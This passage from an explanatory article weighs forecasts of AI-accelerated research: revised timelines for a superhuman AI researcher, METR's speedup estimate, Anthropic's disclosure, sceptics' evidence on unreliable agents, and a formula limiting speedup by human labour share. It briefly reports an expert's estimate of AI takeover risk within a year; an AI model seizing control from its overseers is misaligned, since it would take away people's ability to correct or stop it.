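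The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts more. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that, mainly because of METR's finding, the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher is most likely to arrive in 2027. Their individual dates for AI beating the top human experts range from September 2027 to September 2028. Their dates had moved later during 2025, and they have since reversed much of that change.

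The agreement between Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely heavily on METR's report, whose most informative evidence is secret. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace also includes very different outcomes. A year would bring about four extra months of progress at the low end and two extra years at the high end.

Anthropic itself gave a similar warning in the papers it filed before its stock market listing. It said it might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Mowshowitz reports. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has probably passed that point already. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such a risk, but it may also benefit if investors believe its technology is improving very fast.

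Way Into AI reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures. An insurer can calculate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but no comparable record exists for AI takeovers, and experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Christiano's figure is best read as a sign of how worried a well-informed specialist has become.

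#### The sceptics' answer

Sceptics point out that agents still can't do real work dependably. The original *AI 2027* scenario had AI completing tasks that take several months by late 2026, whereas Naam finds that agents at OpenAI and Google reach 80% success only on tasks that take minutes. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that there is still no job that existed in 2022 that AI can do from start to finish without supervision.

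This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because an unreliable agent can speed up research as long as people catch its mistakes. Suppose people must still do a share *h* of the work, measured by how long it used to take, and agents do the rest *a* times faster. If the pace of research depends only on labour, it rises by the factor

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/a}$$

If agents work ten times faster than people, the pace of work doubles even when people do 45% of it. So METR's estimate is compatible with agents that need a lot of help.

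The formula also implies that if people still have to do half the work, research can never go more than twice as fast, however quick the agents become. The cycle of self-improvement stalls at that limit unless agents can be trusted with more of the checking and the choice of ideas. The sceptics' evidence matters most here, because the flat 80% horizon suggests that agents are not ready to take over all of this work. However, the estimate is rough, and agents may learn to catch more of one another's mistakes.

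But agents don't need to replace everyone for progress to become very fast. If people's share of the work fell to a fifth, research could move up to five times as fast. People could then have one year to adapt laws, company rules and security checks to changes that would once have taken five.
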